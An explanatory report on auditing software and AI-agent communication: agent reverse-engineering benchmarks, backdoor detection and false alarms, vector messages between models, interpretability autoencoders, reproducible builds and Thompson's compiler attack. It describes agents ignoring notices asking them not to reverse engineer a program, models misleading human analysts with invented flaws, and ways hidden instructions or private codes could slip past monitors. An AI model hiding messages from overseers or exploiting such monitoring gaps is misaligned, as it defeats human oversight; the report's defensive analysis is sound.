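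Programs designed to resist analysis are still harder for most agents. SRE-Bench's protection software encrypts the program and decrypts parts of it as they run. Many protected programs quit if they detect a debugger, but an analyst can prevent this by changing a single instruction. SRE-Bench's programs instead use the result of the debugger check to calculate the decryption key, so attaching a debugger produces the wrong key and the code decrypts to nonsense. The protection software also replaces revealing text in the program with plausible but misleading text.

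On otherwise identical builds, this protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10, though each point it scored cost about 1.5 times as much as on unprotected programs. The usage limits may explain part of the drop in the other two models' scores. Without limits or safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44 to 50% of protected binaries in one attempt, depending on the type of protection, compared with 64% of unprotected ones.

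The researchers also added notices to the program to ask AI systems not to reverse engineer it. Capable agents dismissed the notices at once, and in one configuration the code that displayed the notice helped an agent find the protected part.

### Rebuilding whole programs

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Intezer had AI agents rebuild the source code of the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor used by a hacking group (Zorz, 2026, *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*). GPT-5.6 Sol made the engineering decisions, with Kimi K3 in supporting roles. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the researchers to add a text-completion feature, but the rebuilt Finder still had gaps, for instance with files stored online.

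For TinyTurla-NG, the agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, which compiled to 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of binaries, matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar. The researchers called this "a statement about shape" because functions with the same structure can compute different things.

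They checked behaviour separately by comparing each rebuilt function with its original in a readable translation of the machine code. This is better evidence than similarity, but it depends on the translation and on whatever did the comparing. Heumann's team, by contrast, checked its game byte for byte. Intezer did not say how long the rebuilds took or what they cost, so an auditor can't yet compare the time and cost with those of reading selected functions.

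Intezer advises software companies to obfuscate their products if they want to keep their source code private. SRE-Bench suggests that obfuscation would still slow GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Intezer used, but would do little against GPT-6 Astra.

### Choosing among four answers

GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench is the share of tasks for which the benchmark's private grader accepted at least one of four answers. An auditor has no such grader to pick out the correct answer. An agent that flips a coin to decide whether a binary contains a backdoor will be right at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time.

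GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 191 binaries and failed every attempt on two. On the other 69, it produced both right and wrong answers. Spence and colleagues did not test any way of choosing between them.

An auditor could use the majority answer. On 224 binaries, or 85%, at least three of the four answers were right. On another 23, two were right, and an auditor could identify them only if the two wrong answers differed from each other. On the last 13, only one was right. A majority vote would therefore do between slightly worse and moderately better than a single attempt, which was right 88% of the time. Counting the votes would also take some work, because most of the answers are programs, and two correct programs can look quite different.

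Some tasks give agents a better way to check their work. An agent that has recovered a file from an archive can often compress it again with the supplied program and compare the result with the archive. The malware task has no equivalent check, because the agent has to know which changes to the system were harmful. The instructions also affect results. Claude Opus 5.5's overall success on one attempt rose from 76.3% to 82.1% when the researchers added one sentence explaining how they would grade the malware cleanup.

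A more important difference between SRE-Bench and an audit is that every SRE-Bench binary contained something to find, and the agent knew roughly what to look for. The scores therefore don't measure how often an agent would report a backdoor in a clean program.

### Backdoors and false alarms

Grabowski and colleagues used BinaryAudit, the February 2026 benchmark that includes the lighttpd test, to measure how well AI agents find backdoors in binaries. They put backdoors into several open-source programs, mostly written in C, and did not try hard to hide them. On most tasks, the agent had to give the address of the function with the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. On clean binaries, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time.

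In one of its failures, Opus 4.6 found the backdoor but dismissed it as probably legitimate. The program was dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses to devices, among other things. The researchers had added seven lines that made it run any command it received in a certain undocumented field of a network message. Opus 4.6 found the function and recognized that it ran a command. But dnsmasq also legitimately runs a script to handle address assignments, and the model concluded that this was probably what the function did, without checking where the command came from.

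Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake when it reported that one server would run whatever a user typed after the option "--max-cache-ttl". The source code shows that the program reads that text as a number and never runs it.

A false positive rate of 28% makes an agent nearly useless for screening large numbers of programs. Suppose that one artifact in 1,000 has a backdoor:

```
real alarms     1 × 0.49    =   0.49
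false alarms    999 × 0.28  = 279.72
share real      0.49 / 280.21, or about 1 in 570
```

An alarm raises the chance that an artifact has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 570, and a clean verdict lowers it to about 1 in 1,400. These figures are rough because they combine the best model's detection rate with an average false positive rate across models. They also depend on how common backdoors are among the artifacts. If 1 in 10 had a backdoor, about 16% of alarms would be correct.

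Somebody has to investigate each alarm. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that some projects now get hundreds of bug reports at once, where a popular project used to get two or three a week. He suggests that a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. At two hours each, investigating 570 alarms to find one real backdoor would take more than 1,100 hours.

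Grabowski and colleagues want a false positive rate below 0.001%. At that rate, if one artifact in 1,000 were bad and an agent detected 49% of the bad ones, about 98% of its alarms would be real. Even an agent that caught 88% of backdoors would need a false positive rate of at most about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the agent on about 3,400 clean binaries without a single false alarm.

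Newer models may be more reliable. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported no backdoor in a clean copy of dnsmasq every time, according to *dnsmasq backdoor detect negative*, a results page from Quesma, the company behind BinaryAudit. But this is only one file, and a model with a 28% false positive rate would also be right about most clean files.

Agents also seem to have overcome the tools' problems with Go. Grabowski and colleagues left out programs written in Go because Ghidra and Radare2 handled them so badly. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load one and still didn't return correct data. In SRE-Bench, where agents had the same two tools, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Go than on any other language.

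### Project Ire

Microsoft has tried an agent on real malware. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) described a prototype that decides whether a file is malicious without any information about its origin. It rebuilds the file's control-flow graph with angr and Ghidra, then examines functions one at a time. It records each finding in a "chain of evidence" that a person can review.

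On a public set of Windows drivers, programs that let the system control hardware, Ire caught 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. A second, harder test used nearly 4,000 recent files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify and that were waiting for human experts. In that test, Ire caught 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files.

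In that second test, 89% of the files that Ire flagged were malicious, but this good result depended on how much of the sample was malware. The three percentages are consistent only if the share was roughly 55%. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, the same detection and error rates would mean that about one alarm in 155 was real. That is better than with BinaryAudit's figures, but an auditor would still need to check each alarm before acting on it.

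### People working with a model

If people have to check an agent's findings, it matters how well they work with a model. Basque, Doria and colleagues presented *Decompiling the Synergy* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They had 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineer two small programs, each with a language model's help on one program, chosen at random, and without it on the other. The participants worked in IDA Pro and could not run the programs. The researchers scored each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken.

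With a model's help, novices' score per minute rose by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts barely improved. They finished some functions with standard algorithms much faster, but took longer on two functions with custom code. The participants used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a newer model might help experts more.

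People who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but having more names from the model was not associated with better understanding. This isn't simply because the models were bad at naming, since they named standard algorithms correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Basque and colleagues suspect that thinking of a name forces people to decide what the code does, though people who already understand a program may also find it easier to name things. Either way, sensible names aren't a reliable sign to an auditor that anyone has understood the code.

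The models sometimes misled people. Three participants reported a memory flaw that did not exist, each after a model had suggested it, and spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. Participants who asked the model to look for vulnerabilities generally scored lower. The best performers usually asked their questions when they first opened a function, and asked fewer about each one.

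### When the auditor is a model

At AI companies, one copy of a model already reviews code that another copy wrote. If both copies have the same weaknesses, the reviewer will tend to miss the mistakes that the author made. For example, a model that confuses signed and unsigned integers when it writes a length check may well miss the same mistake when it reviews one.

A second auditor helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first's, and adds nothing when the two always make the same mistakes. Suppose each auditor misses 51% of backdoors and wrongly flags 28% of clean programs, and their errors are independent. If an alarm from either one is enough to flag a program, they miss only 26% of backdoors but flag 48% of clean programs. If both must raise an alarm, they flag only about 8% of clean programs but catch only 24% of backdoors. In that case, if one program in 1,000 has a backdoor,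 about one in 330 flagged programs has one.

When SRE-Bench repeated its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to fail again on the same binaries, which suggests that copies of one model are far from independent. But some binaries are harder than others, so a different model might have failed on many of them too.

There is a little evidence that different models make different mistakes. Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* gives results for a clean copy of Sozu, a program that spreads web traffic across several servers. Eleven of 14 models passed every time. Claude Opus 4.5 passed a third of the time, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. A second model would usually have corrected the first here, but this is only one file.

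Independence is also hard to count on if someone is hiding a backdoor. An author who can use the same public models as the auditor can revise the backdoor until none of them finds it. Grabowski and colleagues expect this to happen with malware, and see it as a reason for defenders to use private models. An author could also give the model an innocent explanation to find, such as by making the backdoor resemble a legitimate feature. The dnsmasq backdoor was missed because it happened to have such a resemblance.

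People therefore need to be able to check a model's report without repeating the whole analysis. Project Ire is designed to allow this. According to its current project page, Microsoft's *Project Ire*, every claim in a report refers to something the system observed, and a separate validator compares the report with the evidence. In one case, Ire classified a function as a defence against debuggers. The validator marked the claim as unsupported, and the report included that doubt.

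When an agent raises an alarm, it's even better if the agent supplies an input that triggers the backdoor, which a person can try on an isolated machine. For the altered dnsmasq, the person would send one network message and see whether the command ran. The same test would have exposed the backdoor Gemini 3 Pro invented in minutes, since the server would have treated the text as a number and run nothing. Auditors could have software try these inputs and pass on only the alarms it confirms. This would screen out some real findings, such as a backdoor behind a password that the agent can't recover, so those would need another route to a human expert.

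No single input can demonstrate that a program is clean, but the agent can break its verdict into smaller claims, for example by listing every place where the program runs a command and the source of each command. To make such a list, Opus 4.6 would have had to trace the command in dnsmasq back to a network message or leave a visible gap. An ordinary search of the disassembly can show whether the list includes every call to the usual system functions, and an expert can then check a few entries by hand.

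## Reverse engineering protocols and messages between AI agents

The backdoor in dnsmasq ran commands that arrived in an undocumented field of a network message. To find out whether anyone had used it, an auditor would have to read the messages as well as the program. AI agents also exchange messages, and an auditor may have a recording of them but no description of their format. Security researchers have methods for such cases, called protocol reverse engineering. A protocol is the set of rules for the format and order of messages.

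### Finding the fields

An analyst needs either recorded traffic or a program that handles the messages, as *Specification-Based Protocol Obfuscation* (2018) explains. Recordings need some cleaning first, because networks split long messages into pieces and wrap each piece in addressing information. Software then sorts the reassembled messages into types and compares messages of the same type. Suppose a recording contains these three:

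```
01 05 68 65 6c 6c 6f
01 02 68 69
02 03 62 79 65
```

Software can align the messages, matching the parts that seem to correspond and leaving gaps where one message is shorter. Some tools do this with algorithms that biologists use to compare DNA. In these three messages, the second byte is 5, 2 and 3, and exactly that many bytes follow it, so it is almost certainly a length. Random bytes would fit all three messages only about once in 17 million tries. In longer messages, though, software tests many possible rules, and some will fit by chance.

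The remaining bytes are the standard codes for "hello", "hi" and "bye". The first byte might be a message type, with 1 for greetings and 2 for farewells, or it might be the sender's number. These messages also don't show whether the length is in bytes or characters. A message containing "é", which takes two bytes in the usual encoding, would show which.

A program that receives messages has to find the fields in them, so an analyst can learn much of the format by watching the program run. Polyglot, which Juan Caballero and colleagues published in 2007, marks each byte of an incoming message and follows the marks through the processor's registers and memory. If the second byte determines how far the program reads, that byte is a length. If the program compares a byte with a few fixed values, the byte is probably a message type. This approach can also work on encrypted traffic, since the program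 has to decrypt a message before using it.

Discoverer, which Weidong Cui and colleagues published the same year, uses recorded messages and doesn't need the program. It splits each message into pieces of text and binary data, groups messages with the same pattern of pieces, and divides a group further when the value of one field seems to determine the format of the rest. Prospex (2009), by Paolo Milani Comparetti and colleagues, also infers the order of messages. It monitors a server as Polyglot would, groups messages that have similar formats and similar effects on the server, and uses whole sessions to infer which kinds of message can follow each other.

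### Learning the order of messages

Prospex produces a state machine, a list of the situations a program can be in and the messages that move it between them. It can learn only from recorded sessions. An auditor who can send messages to the running program can instead use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

Suppose that a server accepts two messages, LOGIN and GET. L* fills in a table by resetting the server, sending a sequence of messages and then testing how the server responds to GET:

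| Messages sent first | Reply to GET |
| --- | --- |
| none | error |
| GET | error |
| LOGIN | data |
| LOGIN, LOGIN | data |
| LOGIN, GET | data |

The first two rows have the same reply, so L* treats them as one state and the other three as another. Sending one more message from either state leads to a row that fits one of the two, so the table already describes a complete machine. Someone must then confirm that the machine is right or supply a counterexample, a sequence on which it is wrong. A counterexample adds rows, and the process repeats. Angluin proved that L* finds the smallest correct machine and that the number of queries grows only moderately with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

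In an audit, nobody can confirm that the state machine is right, so the auditor has to test it on many sequences. If the server has a hidden state that opens only after ten particular messages, and the protocol has 20 message types, there are about 10 trillion sequences of that length to try. As with a backdoor that needs a password, the auditor is more likely to find the hidden state by reading the server's code than by trying sequences. Agents can now do much of this work, as they did in the protocol tasks that Spence and colleagues set.

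### Agents that use published or negotiated formats

Many agents use formats with published rules. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools, and Google announced Agent2Agent in 2025 to connect agents to each other. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) describes both as text protocols. They mainly help products from different companies work together, and don't necessarily save tokens, because labelled fields can make a message longer. Ordinary software can split such a message into its fields, so the auditor has no format to recover. But a field can contain free text such as "handle this invoice the usual way", whose effect depends on the receiver.

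Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets agents agree on message formats themselves. Two agents start in ordinary language. If they often need the same kind of message, one of them writes a document that specifies a format for it, and each has a model write code to handle that format. Later messages include the document's fingerprint, so the receiver can tell which format applies. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language throughout, because code could handle the routine messages without a model.

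An auditor who has the protocol document can check its fingerprint and read the messages. Without it, the auditor has to work out the format by aligning bytes, possibly with few examples, because the next pair of agents may have agreed on a different protocol. Even with the document, the code that an agent's model wrote may not follow it.

In the GibberLink demonstration of February 2025, Anton Pidkuiko and Boris Starkov had two voice agents talk by phone, establish that both were AI, and switch from speech to rapid chirps. The chirps were easier to decode than they sounded, because anyone could use ggwave, the open-source library that produced them, to turn a recording back into text. The library transmits roughly 8 to 16 bytes a second, and English spoken at 150 words a minute carries about 15 bytes of text a second, so the switch probably saved little time. It more clearly saved computation,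 since the agents no longer had to generate and recognise speech.

### Messages made of vectors

Some agents communicate without text. A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which it recalculates in each of its layers. The vectors at a given point in the calculation are called activations. The model also stores other vectors, called keys and values, for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. One model can pass this store, called the KV cache, to another.

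A vector can hold much more information than a token. *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts a token at about 15 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. The receiver may use very little of that capacity.

In Cache-to-Cache, two models read the same question, and a small trained network merges the first model's cache into the second's. The second model then writes the answer. Fu and colleagues report that this was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than using text messages and, on average, 2.5 times as fast. With one pair of models, the cache version took 445 milliseconds and the text version took 1,596, most of it spent writing an 80-token message. The receiving model in the main tests had only 0.6 billion parameters.

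A model that receives another model's cache may answer better without learning anything from that model. On a set of science questions, the receiver scored 39.2% alone, 52.6% with a cache from a different model, and 50.6% with a cache from a second copy of itself. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on another model's knowledge, and part of it presumably came from training the network that merges the caches.

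Several teams have since tested what such messages contribute by swapping them. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave the sending model four made-up facts and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question that it could answer only with those facts. They then delivered either the right cache or one from another example. These are the results over 1,500 trials for each condition:

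| System | What it sends | Correct with the right cache | Correct with another example's cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentMAS | whole cache, to a copy of the same model | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm | cache from 11 of 36 layers | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | cache converted for a different model | 23% | 23% |

Guessing among the four options would be correct 25% of the time. LatentMAS fell below that with the wrong cache because the receiver tended to follow the wrong facts. Cache-to-Cache showed no sign of transmitting the facts, but the test covered only one released version, and another might do better.

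Even LatentMAS gained little from the right cache on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. Its developers report an average gain of 2.8% over text. Cheng and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model and showed that scores were less than 2.8 percentage points higher with the right cache than with the wrong one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered scores by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered them by only 0.4, so receiving a normal-looking cache helped even when its contents came from a different question.

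*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested LatentMAS on 60 hard mathematics problems. LatentMAS raised a small model's score by 15 points, but 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem, so only part of the gain depended on sending the right message. An auditor should therefore try swapping messages between problems before translating any of them. If any message works as well as the right one, the content probably isn't affecting the result on those tasks.

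Other vector messages clearly do transmit content. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split the evidence for science questions between two agents. The receiver answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with the right messages, 72.6% with no messages and 46.8% with messages from other questions. In a simpler task, where one agent looked up a code for the other, changing the code in the sender's table always changed the receiver's answer to match.

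### Why protocol analysis fails on vectors

An auditor who records a cache knows its exact layout, including how many layers and tokens it covers and how many numbers it holds for each. But aligning messages works only if each position always has the same meaning, and a vector can instead represent a concept as a pattern across many numbers. A designer could even rotate all the vectors before sending them and have the receiver rotate them back, which would change nearly every number in the recording without changing how the agents behave.

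Polyglot's method doesn't help because the receiver doesn't read a vector field by field. The receiver multiplies the whole vector by large tables of numbers, so the mark on any one number would spread to almost all the others within a step or two. L* needs a limited list of message types, and vectors have no such list because they can differ by tiny amounts that may or may not matter.

What the auditor can study is the receiving model. Researchers who try to work out how neural networks do their calculations often compare this with reverse engineering a binary, as Chris Olah did in a 2022 essay. The comparison holds up to a point:

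| Binary | Network | Where they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The processor's manual defines every instruction | The network's design defines every calculation | An instruction such as "jump if zero" is already a readable step. A single multiplication in a network means little by itself |
| Program bytes | Weights, the numbers that training sets | A compiler usually made the bytes from source code. The weights never had a source |
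| Values in registers and memory | Activations | A program usually keeps a value in one place. A network can spread it over many numbers |
| Recompiling the source and comparing bytes | Turning a description back into a vector | The compiler existed before the decompiled source. Researchers usually train the network that rebuilds the vector together with the one that describes it |

Neural networks are easier to study in one respect, because the auditor can pause the calculation anywhere, change any number and run it again. But a network has no original source, so no equivalent of matching decompilation can confirm that a description of it is complete.

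### Turning activations into text

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula trained on labelled examples to detect one property in a vector, such as whether a message concerns money. Running a probe on every message takes little compute, but the probe detects only the property it was trained to detect.

Natural language autoencoders are more open-ended. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a version built at Anthropic, in which one language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

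These descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This helped the team find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a source that wasn't mentioned in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur at several tokens.

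A description can be false even when the vector rebuilt from it is accurate. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the right thing. Suppose the model that writes the descriptions always swaps "buy" and "sell", and the model that rebuilds the vectors reverses the swap. The rebuilt vectors are exactly as good as before, but a person reading the descriptions gets every trade backwards. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

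Denamganaï also tested this on two models. A judge model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set where every other account had one or two false details. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched a judge given evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% was a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other when given the descriptions, compared with 92 to 100% when given the transcript. In another test, a hint in the prompt sometimes changed the model's answer. A probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had changed the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. A probe may be the better tool for a question that an auditor can state in advance.

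More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more informative. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that after an early improvement, the descriptions got worse at revealing the method a model had used on a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but when the researchers used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

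The length of these descriptions is also a problem for messages between agents. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens. In the timing example from Cache-to-Cache, the cache covered 170 tokens, so describing a single layer at every token would take 85,000 tokens, over 1,000 times as many as the text message the cache replaced. These autoencoders also take activations as input, not keys and values, so someone would have to train a new one for caches. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging up to 256 activations at a time. This made a secret word harder to recover, but it helped reveal that a model had invented a passage, as long as the passage filled the whole averaged stretch.

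### Replacing a message with its translation

An auditor can test a translation on the agent that was supposed to receive the message. The auditor runs the receiver on a few hundred tasks with the original vectors, then on the same tasks with the text translations, and compares the receiver's behavior. The test also needs a control, such as the translation of a message from another task, because any translation would pass if the receiver ignored its messages.

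Suppose the receiver succeeds on 90% of tasks with the original messages, 80% with the translations and 50% with translations from other tasks. The translations then preserve 30 of the 40 percentage points that depend on content, or 75%. *SharedSAE* (2026) scores rebuilt activations on a similar scale, where 1 means the model's behaviour is unchanged and 0 means the rebuilt activation works no better than an average one. The auditor should also compare individual answers, since the receiver can have the same success rate with two versions of the messages but fail on different tasks.

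The auditor can put the translation in the receiver's prompt as text, or have a model turn it back into a vector. Text in the prompt is easier to interpret, but changing the prompt may itself affect the receiver. Rebuilding the vector leaves the prompt unchanged, but the reconstruction may rely on a private code like the swap of "buy" and "sell". Rewording the text before rebuilding the vector can expose some of these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, or translating them into French, made reconstruction only slightly worse. Denamganaï used a reconstructor from a different family and found signs of a private code in one of the two autoencoders.

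A rebuilt vector can be very close to the original and still have a different effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that training a module to reproduce a model's output reproduced behaviour better than training it to reproduce the model's activations. An auditor therefore has to run the receiver with the rebuilt vector and can't rely on that vector's distance from the original.

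In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) ran a test of this kind on small networks that had learned to exchange vectors while playing games. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. The researchers built a dictionary that paired a vector with a human phrase if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They then replayed recordings of human drivers, translated the drivers' phrases into vectors and sent these to a trained network driving the other car.

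The average reward was 1.54 with the dictionary, 1.35 with random translations and 1.93 when two networks communicated directly. The shares of games completed were 67%, 64% and 71%, respectively. Random translations did almost as well as the dictionary on completion, so the completion rate is weak evidence of translation quality. The reward is better evidence, and it suggests that much was lost in translation.

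That test went from text to vectors, but an auditor needs to go from vectors to text. To test this direction, Andreas and colleagues translated the networks' vectors into phrases and had a simulated human listener guess which of two situations each phrase came from. The listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 77% when the phrases came from human drivers. Translation worked much better in a simpler game about naming colours.

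The studies of language models are less direct. Cheng and colleagues also put the sender's made-up facts into the receiver's prompt as text, and the receiver answered nearly every question correctly, but that text was the original information, not a translation of the cache. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked inside one model at a time. When the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of its activation, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and replaced the original with it. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently wrote "mouse", but Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. Adding only the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions worked on Opus about half the time.

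A translation can also be false and still pass the test. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, a listener has to pull one of two levers depending on whether a shape is large or small, but the listener's language has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever, even though "many" is more accurate. An auditor who wants to know what the agents represent, as well as what they will do, should also test what a reader believes after reading the translation.

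If only one message in a million contains a hidden instruction, a translation that leaves it out will also behave like the original in nearly any test. The operator can still keep the instruction from reaching the receiver by discarding the vector and always delivering the translated text, just as a user who runs a reconstructed program avoids an attack that the decompiler missed. The text has to go into the prompt as words, preferably after rewording, and the system loses most of the speed that vectors were meant to provide.

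## Requiring code that people can read or machines can check

An operator who always delivers translated text in place of vectors no longer has to analyse the vectors. Buyers and regulators can take the same approach to programs, and refuse any artifact whose producer doesn't supply it in a form that an auditor can check. That form can be source code, an explanation or a proof:

| What the producer delivers | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
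| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code that a compiler turns into the running program | The binary came from this source | Whether anyone who reads the source will notice what it does |
| An explanation of an opaque artifact | Individual claims, by testing each one | Anything the explanation leaves out |
| A proof attached to the artifact | The artifact has the stated property | Whether that property covers the harm in question |

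Source code meets the requirement only if it is what the producer builds and runs. Since version 0.3.0 of Zero, software has generated the text from a stored graph, so the text is an explanation of the program. The shorthand in *Token Sugar* qualifies because software can expand it exactly into ordinary Python. The requirement also has to cover everything that comes with the source. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps people check where binaries come from, relays a report of malware in a collection of Linux packages. The packages fetched a component whose installation script was a compiled binary that ran automatically.

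### An explanation beside an opaque artifact

A model can easily write an explanation for any artifact, but an explanation alone guarantees nothing, and people tend to believe it anyway. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers often had an agent write a plan before it started, and several then judged the finished work largely by the plan. One said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does". Another estimated that an agent's account of why it did something is wrong 10% of the time, and said that it sounds confident regardless. The interviews took place in mid-2025, so that figure may not hold for newer agents.

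An explanation is more useful if a test could prove it wrong. An auditor can do little with "This program prepares invoices," but can check "This program contacts one address, and only after the user presses Send" in a sandbox and in the disassembly. Such checks cover only the claims in the explanation, so an accurate description of every ordinary feature of lighttpd could still omit the backdoor that Grabowski and colleagues added. If the explanation were complete and precise enough for a computer to execute, the user could run it and discard the artifact.

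### Showing that the binary came from the source

A producer who hands over clean source may have built the binary from something else. An auditor can compile the source again and compare the files, but they often differ even when the producer is honest, because a build may record the date or the name of the folder it ran in, or process files in a different order. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate identical files, bit for bit. Matching decompilation also compares a recompiled binary with the original, but here the producer supplies the source and the compiler settings.

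Making builds reproducible has taken years. A study summarised by Reproducible Builds found that up to 93% of the packages in Nix, a system for building and installing software, rebuilt identically in 2024. Dates were a common cause of failure. In May 2026 the Linux distribution Debian stopped letting new packages move towards its next release unless they can be reproduced, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026). It also blocks existing packages that stop being reproducible, though the release team allows for exceptions. Borisov reports in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* that over 98% of builds for that release were already reproducible.

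A build can be reproducible without anyone having reproduced it, so OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for one that somebody has independently confirmed. Users can rely on others for this confirmation. In a demonstration for Debian, the tool repro-threshold requires signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it installs a package. It also refuses to install a package if any of its dependencies fails the check.

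*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes an attack that such rebuilding could expose. In 2015, attackers persuaded iPhone developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The copy added malicious code to apps whose source was clean. One security company estimated that it infected more than 4,000 apps. Rebuilding one of these apps from its source with the genuine Xcode would have produced different bytes from the infected version.

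A prompt can't replace source code in this check because a model may produce a different program from the same prompt each time, so a mismatch would prove nothing.

### Thompson's compiler

If every rebuilder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary and agree that it is correct. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how someone could corrupt a compiler without leaving any trace in its source, using the Unix login program as his target.

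He first changed the C compiler to recognise the source of the login program and add a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed that, so he added another rule:

```
to compile a program:
    if it is the login program, add a secret password
    if it is this compiler, add both of these rules
    translate the result into machine code
```

Thompson compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler and deleted both rules from the source, which left the source clean. But the C compiler is written in C, so anyone who wanted a new copy had to compile it with the installed binary. The binary recognised the compiler's source and added both rules to the new copy. To do this it had to contain a full copy of its own additions, which is why Thompson's lecture begins with the puzzle of writing a program that prints its own text.

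An auditor could read all the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from its source would produce the same infected binary. A disassembler would show the extra code if someone thought to look for it in the compiler and nobody had corrupted the disassembler too. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He pointed out that any program that handles other programs could carry such an attack, and that it would be harder to find in hardware.

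Thompson did build the compiler, though by Wheeler's account it was never released to outsiders. Because of a mistake, it grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. Criminals have since used a cruder version of the idea. In 2009 researchers found the Induc virus, which infected Delphi compilers so that every program they produced carried the virus.

### Compiling the compiler twice

David A. Wheeler's defence, diverse double-compiling, develops a short suggestion by Henry Spencer. It needs a second compiler. Suppose the suspect compiler is a binary A, and its producer says that A is what you get when A compiles the source S. The auditor finds an unrelated compiler T that can also compile S, and does the following:

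| Step | Compiler | Source | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The producer's claim | A | S | A |
| First compilation | T | S | B |
| Second compilation | B | S | C |

B and A will contain different bytes because T chooses its instructions differently. But both are supposed to be translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output when they compile S. A produces a copy of itself when it compiles S, so C should be identical to A in every bit.

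If A contains Thompson's two rules, it adds them whenever it compiles S. B came from T, which has no such rules, so B doesn't add them to C. The files then differ, so the auditor knows something is wrong.

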